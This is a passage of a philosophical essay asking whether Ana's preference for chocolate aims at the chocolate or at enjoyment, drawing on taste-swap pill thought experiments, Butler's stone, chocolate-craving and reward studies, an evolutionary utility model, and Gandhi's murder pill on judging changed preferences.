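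Perhaps, then, Ana wants chocolate tomorrow for its own sake, on condition that she still likes it. The swap makes the condition fail, which cancels the desire, so she has no complaint when no chocolate comes. But knowing that she would rather have chocolate than not if she still likes it doesn't settle how either evening compares with one on which she no longer does. A comment under the post suggests that a conditional desire may require ranking satisfaction above cancellation. If Ana ranks them that way, the swap is a loss for her, and she will be content only if the vanilla makes up for it.

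If she ranks them equally, a conditional want for chocolate implies that she will accept the swap, but the vanilla plays no part in her decision. She would be just as content with a pill that ended her liking for chocolate and left vanilla as dull as ever. Hardly anyone would be, so a conditional want for chocolate can't fully explain most people's answers. Most people must also want enjoyment, or something close to it.

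Shaw doubts that we need the category of cancelled desires. Tom wants to eat, loses the desire, and then eats anyway so as not to offend his host. McDaniel and Bradley think it is plainly wrong to say that the meal satisfied his earlier desire, or that going to bed without eating would have frustrated it. Shaw replies that "satisfied" has more than one meaning. It can mean that what Tom wanted has happened, which is true, or that eating ended his desire in the normal way, which is false because he had already lost it. Shaw thinks the puzzle comes from confusing these meanings. The conditional explanation of Ana's answer doesn't depend on who is right, because Shaw still accepts that a desire for a moonlit swim plausibly gives a reason only while it lasts.

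Another doubt is whether Ana had a condition in mind before anyone asked her. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) reports Liz Harman's suggestion that many apparently conditional desires, such as a child's wish to be a fireman, are unconditional desires the person hasn't thought through. The child assumes he will still want to be a fireman as an adult. The post replies that treating the wish as conditional explains why he is no worse off if he grows up wanting something else. Harman's suggestion still seems a fair caution about thought experiments. Ana may simply have wanted chocolate, and only formed a view about losing the taste for it when someone described the pill.

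### A pill that leaves chocolate alone

Shaw quotes Wittgenstein's example of a man who wants an apple until a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite. It would be absurd to conclude that he had wanted the punch all along. The swap pill resembles the punch in that it takes away most of Ana's liking for chocolate, but it also gives her an equally enjoyable dessert. If she is content, either change could be the reason.

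A better experiment would make only one of these changes. Suppose a pill makes vanilla as enjoyable as chocolate without changing how much she enjoys chocolate, and the shop has only vanilla. If she wants chocolate merely as a cause or an instance of enjoyment, she loses nothing by having vanilla. If she wants chocolate for itself as long as she likes it, she would still rather have chocolate, because she still likes it.

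The two pills can give different results for the same person. Let Ana's utility be her enjoyment, minus 2 if she still loves chocolate and doesn't get any:

U = enjoyment − 2 × L

Here L is 1 if she loves chocolate and goes without it, and 0 otherwise. Strongly enjoyed dessert gives her 10 points of enjoyment.

| Evening | Enjoyment | L | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pill, chocolate | 10 | 0 | 10 |
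| Swap pill, vanilla | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pill that improves only vanilla, vanilla | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Pill that improves only vanilla, chocolate | 10 | 0 | 10 |

This Ana is exactly indifferent to the swap, so premise 2 is true of her. Premise 3 then implies that she wants chocolate only for the enjoyment. But on an evening when she loves both desserts equally, she would give up as much as 2 points of enjoyment to have chocolate instead of vanilla. She therefore wants chocolate partly for itself, so premise 3 is false as a general principle.

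Ana's function gives weight to chocolate only while she loves it. The earlier formula for Ben's snacks seemed to rule this out because it gave the food the same weight whatever he liked. Under that formula, he could be indifferent between a chocolate and an equally enjoyable banana only if the food itself had no weight.

Preferences like hers are not especially strange. A keen chess player may prefer chess to a card game she would enjoy just as much, and not mind that she may have given up chess for cards in ten years. She cares about chess while she is a chess player, but she has no wish to remain one.

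### Cases that separate the explanations

Suppose a drug could give Ana the enjoyment of an excellent dessert with nothing in her mouth, while leaving her tastes unchanged. If chocolate is only a cause of enjoyment, the drug is as good as dessert. The drug is also as good if her end is to enjoy herself in any way, but not if her end is to enjoy food. If she has a conditional want for chocolate, the drug doesn't satisfy it, because she still likes chocolate and hasn't got any. If she refused the drug, that would count against the causal explanation, but would leave open whether she wants chocolate itself or the enjoyment of eating.

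In a more ordinary case, Ana stops enjoying chocolate. *How Do We Differ When We Differ in Taste?* describes Adrie eating a hundred olives in a row. By the end she is slightly disgusted, though she could truthfully tell her host that they taste the same as before. If Ana reached that point with chocolate, she would have no reason to eat another square on any of the three explanations. It would give her no enjoyment, it would not be an instance of enjoyment, and the condition for her wanting it would not be met. An unconditional want, by contrast, does not depend on enjoyment. A family may eat the same dry cake every Christmas, although nobody enjoys it, because they want to have that cake at Christmas.

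A taste can also fade before the food arrives. On Monday Ana orders a box of chocolates for Friday, and someone tells her that by then she will no longer like chocolate and no new pleasure will have replaced it. For a small fee she can take a pill that preserves her taste until the weekend. If she wants enjoyment, whether eating chocolate causes it or is an instance of it, the fee may be worth paying, because otherwise she loses Friday's pleasure. If she wants chocolate only on condition that she likes it, and considers losing that want just as good as satisfying it, she has no reason to pay.

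The table assumes that ranking for the conditional want, and assumes that the end in the instance column is any enjoyment at all.

| What Ana considers today | Chocolate as a cause | Eating it as an instance | Chocolate on condition that she likes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The swap pill, then vanilla | content | content | content |
| Equally enjoyable vanilla while she still loves chocolate | content | content | would rather have chocolate |
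| Equal enjoyment with no food, her tastes unchanged | content | content | would rather have chocolate |
| Chocolate she won't enjoy, or no chocolate | indifferent | indifferent | indifferent |
| Her taste fades and nothing replaces it | minds | minds | doesn't mind |

The cause and instance columns are identical, and would stay identical if more cases were added. If Ana wants only enjoyment, an evening contains the same amount of it whether eating produced the enjoyment or was part of it. The same utility function, with enjoyment as its input, represents both versions of her, and both make the same choices between all possible evenings and lotteries. Deciding between the two descriptions would require a theory of what enjoyment is, or evidence about how Ana thinks of her dessert.

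A conditional want also produces the same ranking as a want for a combination if cancellation ranks as low as frustration. Suppose Ana has a conditional want of this kind. Her only good evenings are then those on which she both likes chocolate and has some. Someone who wants that combination, like the person who wants tea with sugar, ranks the evenings exactly as Ana does.

Bradley thinks a desire involves more than such rankings. The blog post's author asks him about a person who is stuck with a craving for chocolate. She would rather satisfy it than not, but that doesn't seem to imply that she wants chocolate, even conditionally. Bradley answers that a desire is "warmer" than a preference, with more pull, like an urge, and that preferences can also come from aversions or judgments of value. If so, two people could have the same utility function but different desires.

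### Conditions and purposes

The philosophical basis for separating a condition from a purpose is Korsgaard's 1983 paper *Two Distinctions in Goodness*. She argues that philosophers often confuse two questions by treating all value as either intrinsic or instrumental. One is where a thing's goodness comes from. An intrinsically good thing has its goodness in itself, while an extrinsically good thing gets it from something else. The other is how people value the thing. They value a final good as an end and an instrumental good as a means. "Final" here means the same as "terminal", but "intrinsic" does not.

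Something can therefore be both a final good and extrinsically good. Korsgaard finds an example in Kant, who held that happiness is good only if the happy person has a good will. The goodness of happiness thus depends on something outside it, but people still want happiness as an end rather than as a means to a good will. The enamelled frying pan is similar, since the cook values it for its own sake but would stop valuing it if it were useless.

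Korsgaard is writing about value, but preferences can have the same structure. Suppose a woman wants to go to a party if she is well that evening. Her wish to go depends on her health, but she wouldn't be going for the sake of it. Similarly, Ana's preference for chocolate could depend on her enjoying it without enjoyment being its purpose. Ana's case is harder to judge because eating chocolate produces enjoyment, whereas going to a party doesn't make anyone well.

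One of Piper's definitions counts an end as intentionally instrumental to happiness if a person wants it *only if* she believes that it results in happiness. Someone who wants chocolate for itself, on condition that she will enjoy it, also meets this definition, so the definition doesn't separate instrumental wants from conditional ones. Elsewhere, Piper describes a person who works for an end "only if and because" it results in happiness, and for no other reason. The word "because" separates the two kinds of want, but the swap pill can't test whether it applies.

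### What Ana wants now for tomorrow

The English philosopher R. M. Hare sorted preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. On Sunday evening, a man wants to stay up reading, which is a now-for-now preference. He also wants his alarm to wake him at six the next day, which is a now-for-then preference. At six he will want to keep sleeping, which is a then-for-then preference.

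In these terms, premise 2 concerns a now-for-then preference, so Ana's craving for chocolate this minute is irrelevant to it. The premise is that she now has no preference between having chocolate tomorrow with her present tastes and having vanilla tomorrow with the swapped tastes, given that she would enjoy them equally.

A now-for-then preference can rest on a mistaken prediction of one's own future tastes. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who wants apples today and wrongly believes she will still want them tomorrow, when she would want oranges. If she asks for tomorrow's apples in advance, she is acting on that mistake. Premise 2 avoids this problem by stipulating what Ana will enjoy in each case.

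Hare's view about these preferences suggests another reason for accepting the pill. He thought that, at any moment, people should want most to satisfy as fully as possible both what they want now for now and what they will want later for that later time. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes this requirement and remarks that it can easily look ad hoc. Someone who met the requirement would accept the pill because each evening she would get what she wanted then. Her answer would reflect a policy towards her own future wants, and would be the same whatever she now wanted chocolate for.

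We could test for such a policy with other pills. If Ana accepts the dessert swap but refuses to exchange her love of Bach for an equally strong love of advertising jingles, she doesn't have a general policy of deferring to her future wants, so her answer about dessert is evidence about her attitude to dessert in particular. Another pill could make her want vanilla without making her enjoy it. Someone who follows Hare's requirement has no objection to this pill as long as she gets the vanilla, but someone who wants enjoyment should refuse it.

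If Ana passes these checks, her acceptance of the swap shows that her preference for chocolate depends on her enjoying it, but not that chocolate is a means to enjoyment. She could want chocolate for itself, but only for as long as she likes it. Ruling that out would require her to be equally content with vanilla on an evening when she still loved chocolate. Even then, her choices would not show whether she eats chocolate to produce enjoyment or whether eating it with relish is one way of enjoying herself.

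## What a craving for chocolate aims at: pleasure, food or fitness

None of the tests on Ana's tastes has ruled out that she is after enjoyment. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, thought that a desire for food could not aim at enjoyment, because people enjoy food only if they already want it. His argument is partly about how desire and pleasure depend on each other, so experiments on craving and hunger are relevant to it. The craving might instead aim at evolutionary fitness, since people's ancestors presumably came to like rich food because it helped them survive and have children.

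### Butler's stone

Butler's eleventh sermon (1726) asks, in effect, why people enjoy eating food and don't enjoy swallowing a stone. Butler's answer is that they have an appetite for food and none for stones. He concludes that appetites are for "external things themselves" and not for the pleasure that comes from them. Applied to Ana, the argument runs:

1. Ana enjoys eating chocolate because it satisfies a desire for chocolate that she already had. Without the desire, she wouldn't enjoy it.
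2. If a desire has to exist before a pleasure can occur, it isn't a desire for the sake of that pleasure.

Therefore, Ana doesn't want chocolate for the sake of the pleasure.

Butler accepted that people want to be happy. He called this general wish self-love, and thought people had it alongside particular appetites for things like food.

Premise 1 is not true of every pleasure. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, points out that people enjoy a cool breeze or a colourful sunset without first wanting one, so he takes Butler to mean only that some pleasures depend on an earlier desire. A football supporter's pleasure when her team wins does depend on one, since she wouldn't enjoy the result if she hadn't wanted it. Chocolate seems closer to the breeze. If a colleague hands Ana a square while she is thinking about her tax return, she will probably enjoy it, although she hadn't been wanting any.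 Butler could reply that she has a standing appetite for chocolate, but that isn't a desire if it only means that she tends to enjoy chocolate when she gets it.

### Sober's reply

In *Hedonism and Butler's Stone*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) argues that Butler's premises, even if true, do not refute psychological hedonism, the theory that pleasure and the avoidance of pain are the only things people ultimately want. According to Sober, the premises are about what people want, whereas hedonism is about why they want it. A hedonist can agree that Ana wants chocolate and add that she wants it because she thinks it will give her pleasure.

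Tilley explains the mistake by separating a pleasure from the expectation of it. Ana expects to enjoy some chocolate, so she wants it, so she eats it, and then she enjoys it. The enjoyment comes after the desire, as Butler says, but the expectation comes before it, so Premise 2 is false. Similarly, people buy lottery tickets because they hope to win, even though nobody can win without buying a ticket first.

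The Scottish judge Lord Kames, in a book first published in 1751, gave a version of the argument that seems to meet this objection. Kames thought that if Ana gets no pleasure from something unless she wants it, she can't expect pleasure from it until she wants it, so the expectation can't come before the desire. Tilley replies that people can have other reasons to expect pleasure, such as when a friend whose taste Ana trusts tells her about a hazelnut chocolate she has never heard of.

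Tilley then tries to improve Kames's argument by supposing that only an existing desire gives *strong* evidence of future pleasure, but this doesn't work either. Suppose the hazelnut chocolate shares many ingredients with bars Ana has always enjoyed, and its other ingredients have never spoiled anything for her. Then, even before she wants the chocolate, she has strong evidence that she will enjoy it, and that evidence may make her want it.

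Sober's reply shows that Butler's conclusion doesn't follow, but not that Ana wants chocolate for the pleasure, because "why she wants it" can refer to a cause as well as a purpose. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore accepts that desire and pleasure may always go together. He suggests that the thought of a drink can be pleasant in itself, and that this present pleasure helps produce the desire. If Ana's desire for chocolate arises this way, pleasure helps cause it but isn't what she wants.

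Some philosophers think Butler was attacking a more extreme view, on which every desire is a desire for pleasure. On this view, "Ana wants chocolate" is a loose way of saying that she wants the pleasure she connects with chocolate. Supporters will read the desire for chocolate in premise 1 the same way, so the premise doesn't contradict them. Tilley concludes that Butler's argument begs the question against them, though it may persuade people who haven't taken a side. The taste-pill argument needs only the weaker claim that Ana really does want chocolate, for the sake of enjoying it.

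Tilley uses Butler's premise more modestly, to answer a common argument that we normally feel pleasure when we get what we wanted, so pleasure was probably what we wanted all along. This argument depends on there being no equally good explanation of the pattern. But if some pleasures occur because a desire has been fulfilled, there is another explanation, namely that the supporter is pleased because she wanted her team to win, whatever her reason for wanting it. So Ana's enjoyment of the chocolate she wanted is poor evidence that enjoyment was her aim. What she says about the taste pill is better evidence, because the pill separates the enjoyment from the chocolate.

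### What satisfies a craving

Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his student Willa Michener wanted to know whether people who crave chocolate are after the experience of eating it or the effects of its active compounds, such as caffeine and the related stimulant theobromine. To separate the two, they used white chocolate, which has the sweetness and texture of chocolate without those compounds or the aroma, and cocoa capsules, which supply the compounds without any flavour (Michener and Rozin, 1994, *Pharmacological versus sensory factors in the satiation of chocolate craving*).

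Michener's thesis, *Pharmacological and sensory factors in chocolate craving* (1994), reports an experiment on 45 people who craved chocolate at least once a week. When a craving began, they took one of six treatments, which included a chocolate bar, white chocolate with the same number of calories, and capsules with the same active compounds as the bar. They rated their craving, hunger, mood and energy before the treatment, just after it and 90 minutes later.

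| Treatment | Sweetness and texture | Active compounds | Chocolate aroma | Effect on craving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chocolate bar | yes | yes | yes | reduced it |
| White chocolate | yes | no | no | partly reduced it |
| White chocolate and cocoa capsules | yes | yes | no | same as white chocolate alone |
| Cocoa capsules | no | yes | no | virtually none |
| Placebo capsules | no | no | no | virtually none |
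| Nothing | no | no | no | virtually none |

The most informative comparison is between the chocolate bar and the white chocolate with capsules. The combination supplied almost everything in the bar except the aroma, but it didn't satisfy the craving as well. Michener told The Daily Pennsylvanian, in *Why do people eat chocolate* (1994), that "you need the flavor of chocolate to satisfy the craving for chocolate".

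Morris and Taren, in *Eating Your Way to Happiness*, interpret the experiment more cautiously. They think white chocolate could have a weaker effect because it lacks the aroma, the compounds or both. That would be fair if the experiment had compared only white and ordinary chocolate. But adding the compounds to white chocolate made no difference, which suggests that their absence does not explain the weaker effect.

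Later research has found that chocolate's compounds do affect people. Casperson and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Chocolate's Sugar Content Enhances Its Psychoactive Effects and Intake*, gave people small samples of chocolate and found that they scored higher for feelings of excitement after one with 90 per cent cocoa. They also cite placebo-controlled experiments in which cocoa powder in capsules made people feel more energetic. These results are compatible with Michener and Rozin's, because cocoa can make people more alert without that being what they crave, just as coffee can keep someone awake even if she drinks it for the taste.

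Hormones don't explain most chocolate craving either. *Perimenstrual chocolate craving* (2009) compared premenopausal and postmenopausal graduates of the same university. Among the premenopausal women, 38 per cent craved chocolate only around menstruation. If hormones alone caused these cravings, craving should have been 38 per cent lower after menopause, but it was only 13.4 per cent lower.

Michener and Rozin's result is good evidence that cravers don't want cocoa for its chemical effects. It doesn't show whether they want the flavour for itself or for the enjoyment. The researchers matched the white chocolate to the bar for calories but not for enjoyment, so it may have worked less well because cravers enjoyed it less. To separate flavour from enjoyment, they would have needed cravers who liked white chocolate as much as the bar. If white chocolate still left them craving, the flavour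 would matter beyond the enjoyment. Even that would be evidence about what ends a craving, which may not be what the person wanted, as in Wittgenstein's example of the punch that took away a man's appetite.

### Eating past the point of pleasure

Another way to separate the food from the enjoyment is to keep the food the same while the enjoyment disappears. In *Changes in brain activity related to eating chocolate*, Dana Small and colleagues (2001) scanned volunteers who ate piece after piece of chocolate until well after they were full. After each piece, the volunteers rated how pleasant it was and how much they wanted another. Chocolate that had been delicious at the start became unpleasant, and they stopped wanting it.

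The volunteers' brain activity also changed. While they found the chocolate pleasant and wanted more, Small's team found greater activity in areas including the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in reward, and the insula, which helps to process taste. When they ate despite being full, other areas were more active, including a different part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes.

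If the volunteers had wanted chocolate whether or not they enjoyed it, they should have gone on wanting it after they stopped enjoying it. Their ratings therefore count against an unconditional want for chocolate. As with Adrie's hundred olives, the ratings don't settle whether someone wants the food for the enjoyment, or wants it for itself but only while she likes it. They also don't show that people stopped wanting chocolate *because* they had stopped enjoying it, since being full could have reduced both the wanting and the enjoyment.

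Looking for pleasure in brain scans would not easily settle the matter. In *Effect of satiety on brain activation during chocolate tasting*, Smeets, de Graaf and colleagues scanned 12 men and 12 women as they tasted chocolate milk, before and after eating their fill of chocolate. In the men, the taste produced more activity in the insula and part of the striatum after eating their fill than before, whereas Small's team had found more activity in those regions when chocolate was still pleasant. Smeets and colleagues also found differences between men and women in several regions. The two teams used different scanning methods and different foods, so neither result refutes the other, but activity in these regions is not a simple measure of enjoyment.

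### Wanting without liking

Butler's premise that people can enjoy only what they already want also causes a problem for the taste pill. If this were true, a pill could make vanilla delicious to Ana only by giving her an appetite for it, but an ideal taste pill is supposed to change what she enjoys without changing what she wants. Work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge suggests that enjoyment doesn't depend so closely on appetite.

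Berridge measures what rats like by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward?* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain's reward areas. The rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved without help. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as usual. In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues found the opposite pattern in mice with unusually high dopamine. These mice ran to a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice but showed no greater sign of liking it.

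In a later experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to back away from the lever. The researchers then gave them injections that made their bodies react as if they were severely short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new condition and all their memories of it were unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge reported this in 2013 as *Instant transformation of learned repulsion into motivational "wanting"*.

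Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks in that title because he means the pull that a reward or a sign of it exerts on an animal, which may differ from a considered desire. If that pull is a kind of desire, his results count against both sides of the dispute about Butler. Rats without dopamine apparently enjoy sugar with no appetite for it, contrary to Butler's claim about food. Rats short of salt seek it with no evident reason to expect pleasure, contrary to the hedonist's claim that all such wants come from expected pleasure. The hedonist can still reply that the rats' pull toward salt isn't a desire, or that the injections gave them an expectation of pleasure that didn't come from their memories.

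Evidence from people is less clear. Sebastian Korb and colleagues (2020) gave 131 volunteers a drug that blocks dopamine, a drug that blocks the brain's natural opioids, or a placebo. Both drugs reduced the effort people made to get rewards, but only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions to receiving rewards they liked. This partly fits Berridge's account, in which liking depends more on opioids than on dopamine. However, neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards.

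Ana's craving may therefore have a different aim from her considered preference. On a bad evening, she might feel drawn to a box of chocolates that she doesn't expect to enjoy. That wouldn't refute her answer about the taste pill, because that answer is about which evening she would prefer, not what she craves.

### Rats that have to taste the food first

Working for food seems to depend on past experience in a way that being drawn to the salt lever did not. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson studied this with rats that learned to press a lever for food when they were not hungry. In an experiment published in 1992, Balleine then made the rats hungry and let them press the lever without giving them any more food for it, so they had to rely on what they already knew. They pressed more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry.

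The same was true in reverse. Rats that learned to press the lever when hungry kept pressing after a full meal, unless they had already tried the food on a full stomach. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal has to discover how good a food is in a new bodily state before it changes how hard it works for the food.

The rats may have been working for pleasure, and had to taste the food to learn how much pleasure it would give. But tasting the food may instead have changed the value they gave to the food itself. A rat would then press the lever to get a pellet it had come to value through enjoyment, rather than to enjoy eating it. Moore drew this distinction between a pleasure that causes a desire and a pleasure that someone desires.

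More recent work makes the first interpretation less likely. In *Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events* (2009), Kate Wassum, Balleine and colleagues blocked opioids in different parts of rats' brains. Rats normally find sugar more palatable when they are hungry, and once they have tasted it in that state, they work harder for it. Blocking opioids in one part of the striatum prevented the rise in palatability but not the extra work. Blocking them in part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and learning, prevented the extra work but not the rise in palatability. If the rats had been working only to maximize palatability, their effort should have changed along with it.

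The rat experiments don't show that people work the same way. Ana can ask herself how she would feel about vanilla after taking a pill she has never tried, which a rat presumably can't do. But if people also learn the value of food partly by tasting it in a particular state, Ana may be bad at predicting how she would feel about a dessert in a state she has never been in.

### Why people like eating at all

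Chocolate is full of sugar and fat, which would have helped our ancestors survive and have children. This is probably a large part of why people enjoy it. But it doesn't follow that Ana eats chocolate to have children.

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people get utility from anything except successful descendants, since descendants are all that count in evolution. In their model, an animal has one decision to make, which is whether to take some food. If it takes the food, it survives and reproduces with probability p. If it leaves the food, it does so with probability q. The animal doesn't know p or q, but it has a signal about each and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. It gets a utility of 1 if it reproduces and 0 if it doesn't, plus an extra utility of y for eating, whatever happens afterwards. So it eats if

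y + (estimate of p − estimate of q) > 0

Mutations give different animals different values of y. The animals with the value that leads to the most successful decisions eventually dominate the population.

If the animals interpret their signals correctly, the best value of y is zero. They eat when they think it will help them reproduce, and a liking for food would only distort their decisions. But if their estimates are wrong in a consistent direction when the decision is close, a liking or a dislike can correct the error. The best y satisfies

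E(p − q | estimate of p − estimate of q = −y) = 0

In words, the animal should be indifferent about eating exactly when its signals, correctly interpreted, would make eating and refusing equally promising.

Samuelson and Swinkels give an example in which p, the chance of success from eating, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. The chance of success from refusing, q, is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. The best value of y, the liking for food, is then 1/3. Suppose that eating offers a 0.45 chance of success and the animal wrongly thinks that refusing offers 0.6. Without any liking for food, it mistakenly refuses. With y = 1/3, eating scores about 0.78, so it eats. The liking can also cause mistakes. If eating offers only 0.2 and the animal's estimate for refusing is 0.5, eating scores 0.53, and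 the animal eats when it should have refused. Averaged over all cases, the liking raises its chance of success from 0.5 to about 0.525. Perfect knowledge would raise it to about 0.556.

Better knowledge would therefore be worth more than a liking, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is much harder for evolution to produce. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots slightly more, while building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on health would take far more trial and error. They also mention Arthur Robson's complementary explanation, which is that animals have to learn which foods are useful where they live. An animal has too few offspring to learn much about food from their number, but it eats often enough to learn from its meals.

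In this model, an action's utility compensates for what the animal fails to understand, so it needn't match the action's value for survival. Courtship needs no utility of its own if the animal likes sex and knows what leads to it. The same reasoning can explain temptation. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, cashews tempt people much more from a bowl in front of them than from a cupboard. They suggest that ancestral humans could judge fairly well whether to go hunting but were worse at judging whether to eat food already in front of them. Selection could then favour a penalty for leaving visible food uneaten, which pushes people to eat it without pushing them into dangerous hunts. Someone with such a penalty might prefer having no cashews in the room to resisting a bowl of them.

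The model also shows why liking food is different from wanting it as a means to descendants. Suppose the animal comes to believe that eating doesn't affect its chance of reproducing. If it had wanted food only for that purpose, it would now be indifferent to eating. But y is still positive, so the animal eats. y is useful because it doesn't depend on the animal's beliefs about reproduction. By the test that classed fluoride toothpaste as instrumental, eating is something this animal wants for its own sake.

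Ana needn't want descendants to want chocolate. She could decide never to have children and enjoy it just as much, and many women still crave it after menopause. Similarly, a courier's employer may pay her by the parcel because deliveries bring in profit, but she may want the money and care nothing about the firm. Natural selection, unlike the employer, has no purpose, so there is even less reason to treat the function of Ana's taste as her aim.

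Samuelson and Swinkels's model leaves open whether y belongs to the food or to the enjoyment. They treat getting utility from eating as the same thing as enjoying food, which is reasonable for their purpose. An ancestor who wanted ripe fruit for its own sake and another who wanted the enjoyment of eating it would have picked the same fruit, as long as nothing else gave them that enjoyment. They would then have had the same chance of leaving descendants, so natural selection would not have favoured either.

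## Judging a change of preferences by the old preferences or the new

In the taste-pill argument, Ana judges the swap by the preferences she has today. She could instead judge it by her later preferences, and someone might well think she should, since those are the ones she would have to live with. The choice hardly matters for desserts, but for some other pills the two standards lead to opposite conclusions.

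### The angel's offer

An agent ranks three outcomes, A above C above B. She can take C now or go on to a second choice between A and B. If she goes on, an angel will change her ranking to B above C above A before she makes the second choice. She knows this, so she knows that if she goes on she will end up with B, the outcome she now likes least. Ben's choice has the same structure, since he can either have a chocolate or take a pill and then have a piece of fruit.

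Suppose her present utilities are 10 for A, 6 for C and 2 for B, and the angel would swap the numbers for A and B. The case for taking C is that a choice is rational if it serves the preferences the agent has when she makes it, and her present utility function gives 6 to C and only 2 to B. This argument assumes that B is just as bad by her present preferences whether or not she comes to like it. That is false for Ben if he wants enjoyment, because a banana he likes is then a different and better outcome than one he doesn't.

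The case for going on is that an agent should maximize her utility, and her utility function will still be hers after the angel changes it. If she goes on, she gets what will by then be her first choice, with a utility of 10, instead of her second choice, C, with a utility of 6.

That comparison is technically weak because utilities have no fixed zero or unit, so her later 10 and her present 6 may be on different scales. Comparing ranks doesn't help much either. Someone who ranks a slap above a burn and a burn above a broken leg gains little from getting her first choice. Judging by later preferences therefore requires some further way to compare satisfaction before and after the change. An agent who judges by her present preferences doesn't need one, because she uses the same utility function throughout.

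The problem gets worse if the agent can choose her new preferences. Suppose an assassin who wants only what his master wants finds a spell that can rewrite his utility function. He could make his immediate death infinitely valuable to himself and then easily bring it about. If he should maximize whatever utility he will have, he should cast the spell. But this would be a disaster by his current utility function, because his master would be furious.

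### The murder pill

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a more familiar example in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Gandhi sincerely doesn't want to kill people. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him want to, because he knows that he would then probably kill people, and he doesn't want that now. According to *preference stability*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, Gandhi refuses because he expects that the pill would lead him to murder people, and he regards their deaths as bad.

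The same reasoning applies even if Gandhi is certain that he would enjoy his new life and never regret taking the pill. If he judged by his later preferences, and expected to have many victims, he would have a reason to take it.

His refusal depends on what he expects to do. If he were going to spend the rest of his life alone on an island, nobody would die because of the pill, so this argument would give him no reason to refuse. He might still refuse because he cares what sort of person he is. A utility function over whole states of the world can include that preference too.

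The conflict is clearer in a variant with money. Someone offers to give you $10, or to murder everyone you love, give you a pill that makes you stop caring about them, and pay you $100. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility to you, and your loved ones' lives are now worth a million. The second offer is worth 100 − 1,000,000 by your present utility function, so you take the $10. By the function you would have after the pill, the deaths count for nothing, so $100 is better than $10. Hardly anyone would take the $100, though the argument for taking it is the same as the argument for going on to the angel's second choice.

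Both examples involve murder, so a critic could say that people reject these offers on moral grounds alone. An imaginary pill devised by the philosopher Richard Arneson avoids this difficulty. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a modified version. Arneson imagines himself married to Sam, attached to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only to read about science. He would live modestly, read obsessively, and be happier over his lifetime than without the pill, although he would have been very happy without it too. To set aside the harm to Sam and the others, we can suppose that they would take similar pills.

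If Arneson judges by his later preferences, he should take the pill. John Rawls objected that views with this implication treat people as "bare persons", who are "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" if the change promises greater satisfaction. Arneson could accept that description. If he cares more about his happiness than about Sam, his present preferences also favour the pill. But if he loves Sam for Sam's own sake, he has good reason to refuse it.

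The same essay argues that refusing the pill would not neglect the interests of Arneson's later self, the contented reader, because that reader's desires will exist only if Arneson takes it. If he refuses, nobody is left with an unsatisfied love of science. People do sometimes treat their later selves unfairly, for example by not saving for old age, but the essay points out that their needs in old age will exist whether or not they save.

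### What a refusal shows

The contrast between these pills and Ana's gives a test for what someone wants for its own sake.

| Offer | Judged by present preferences | Judged by later preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's swap of chocolate and vanilla | acceptable | acceptable |
| Gandhi's murder pill | refuse | accept |
| $100, the deaths and indifference to them, instead of $10 | refuse | accept |
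| Arneson's pill, if he loves Sam for Sam's own sake | refuse | accept |

The right-hand column can't distinguish the cases, because someone who judges by her later preferences will accept almost any pill that leaves her satisfied enough. Her acceptance is therefore weak evidence of what she wants now. The test works only if she judges by her present preferences. Then Ana accepts because the swap preserves the enjoyment she cares about, and Gandhi refuses because the pill would lead to deaths that he objects to now, whether or not he would mind them later.

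*Self-modification, morality, and drugs* applies a similar test to allergies. People with untreated pollen allergies have to care about pollen because it makes them sneeze, but they would gladly take a drug that let them stop caring. The essay discusses whether such willingness to change oneself is a good guide to what is morally insignificant. It seems a better guide to what a person wants than to what matters morally. A callous man might happily take a pill that ended his remaining concern for strangers, but this would not make strangers insignificant. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* includes a related intuition that a pill could change someone's moral opinions without making a wrong act right.

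Someone may refuse a change of preferences for an instrumental reason. A woman who eats spinach for her health, for example, may refuse a pill that would make her hate it. To rule this out, the offer has to guarantee that she will stay just as healthy. If someone refuses even when every further benefit stays the same, she wants the thing for itself and wants it even if she will stop caring about it. If she accepts, she may want it as a means or, like the keen chess player, only if she still likes it.

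### Thirty dollars to eat a cricket

A less gruesome offer shows that whether a pill is acceptable can depend on who takes it. Someone offers a man $30 to eat a cricket, together with a pill that removes his sense of disgust and makes him care only about money. He would like the $30, but he strongly wants to avoid eating insects. He can refuse because he still has this want when he makes the choice. He knows he wouldn't regret eating the cricket after taking the pill, but that is no reason to accept.

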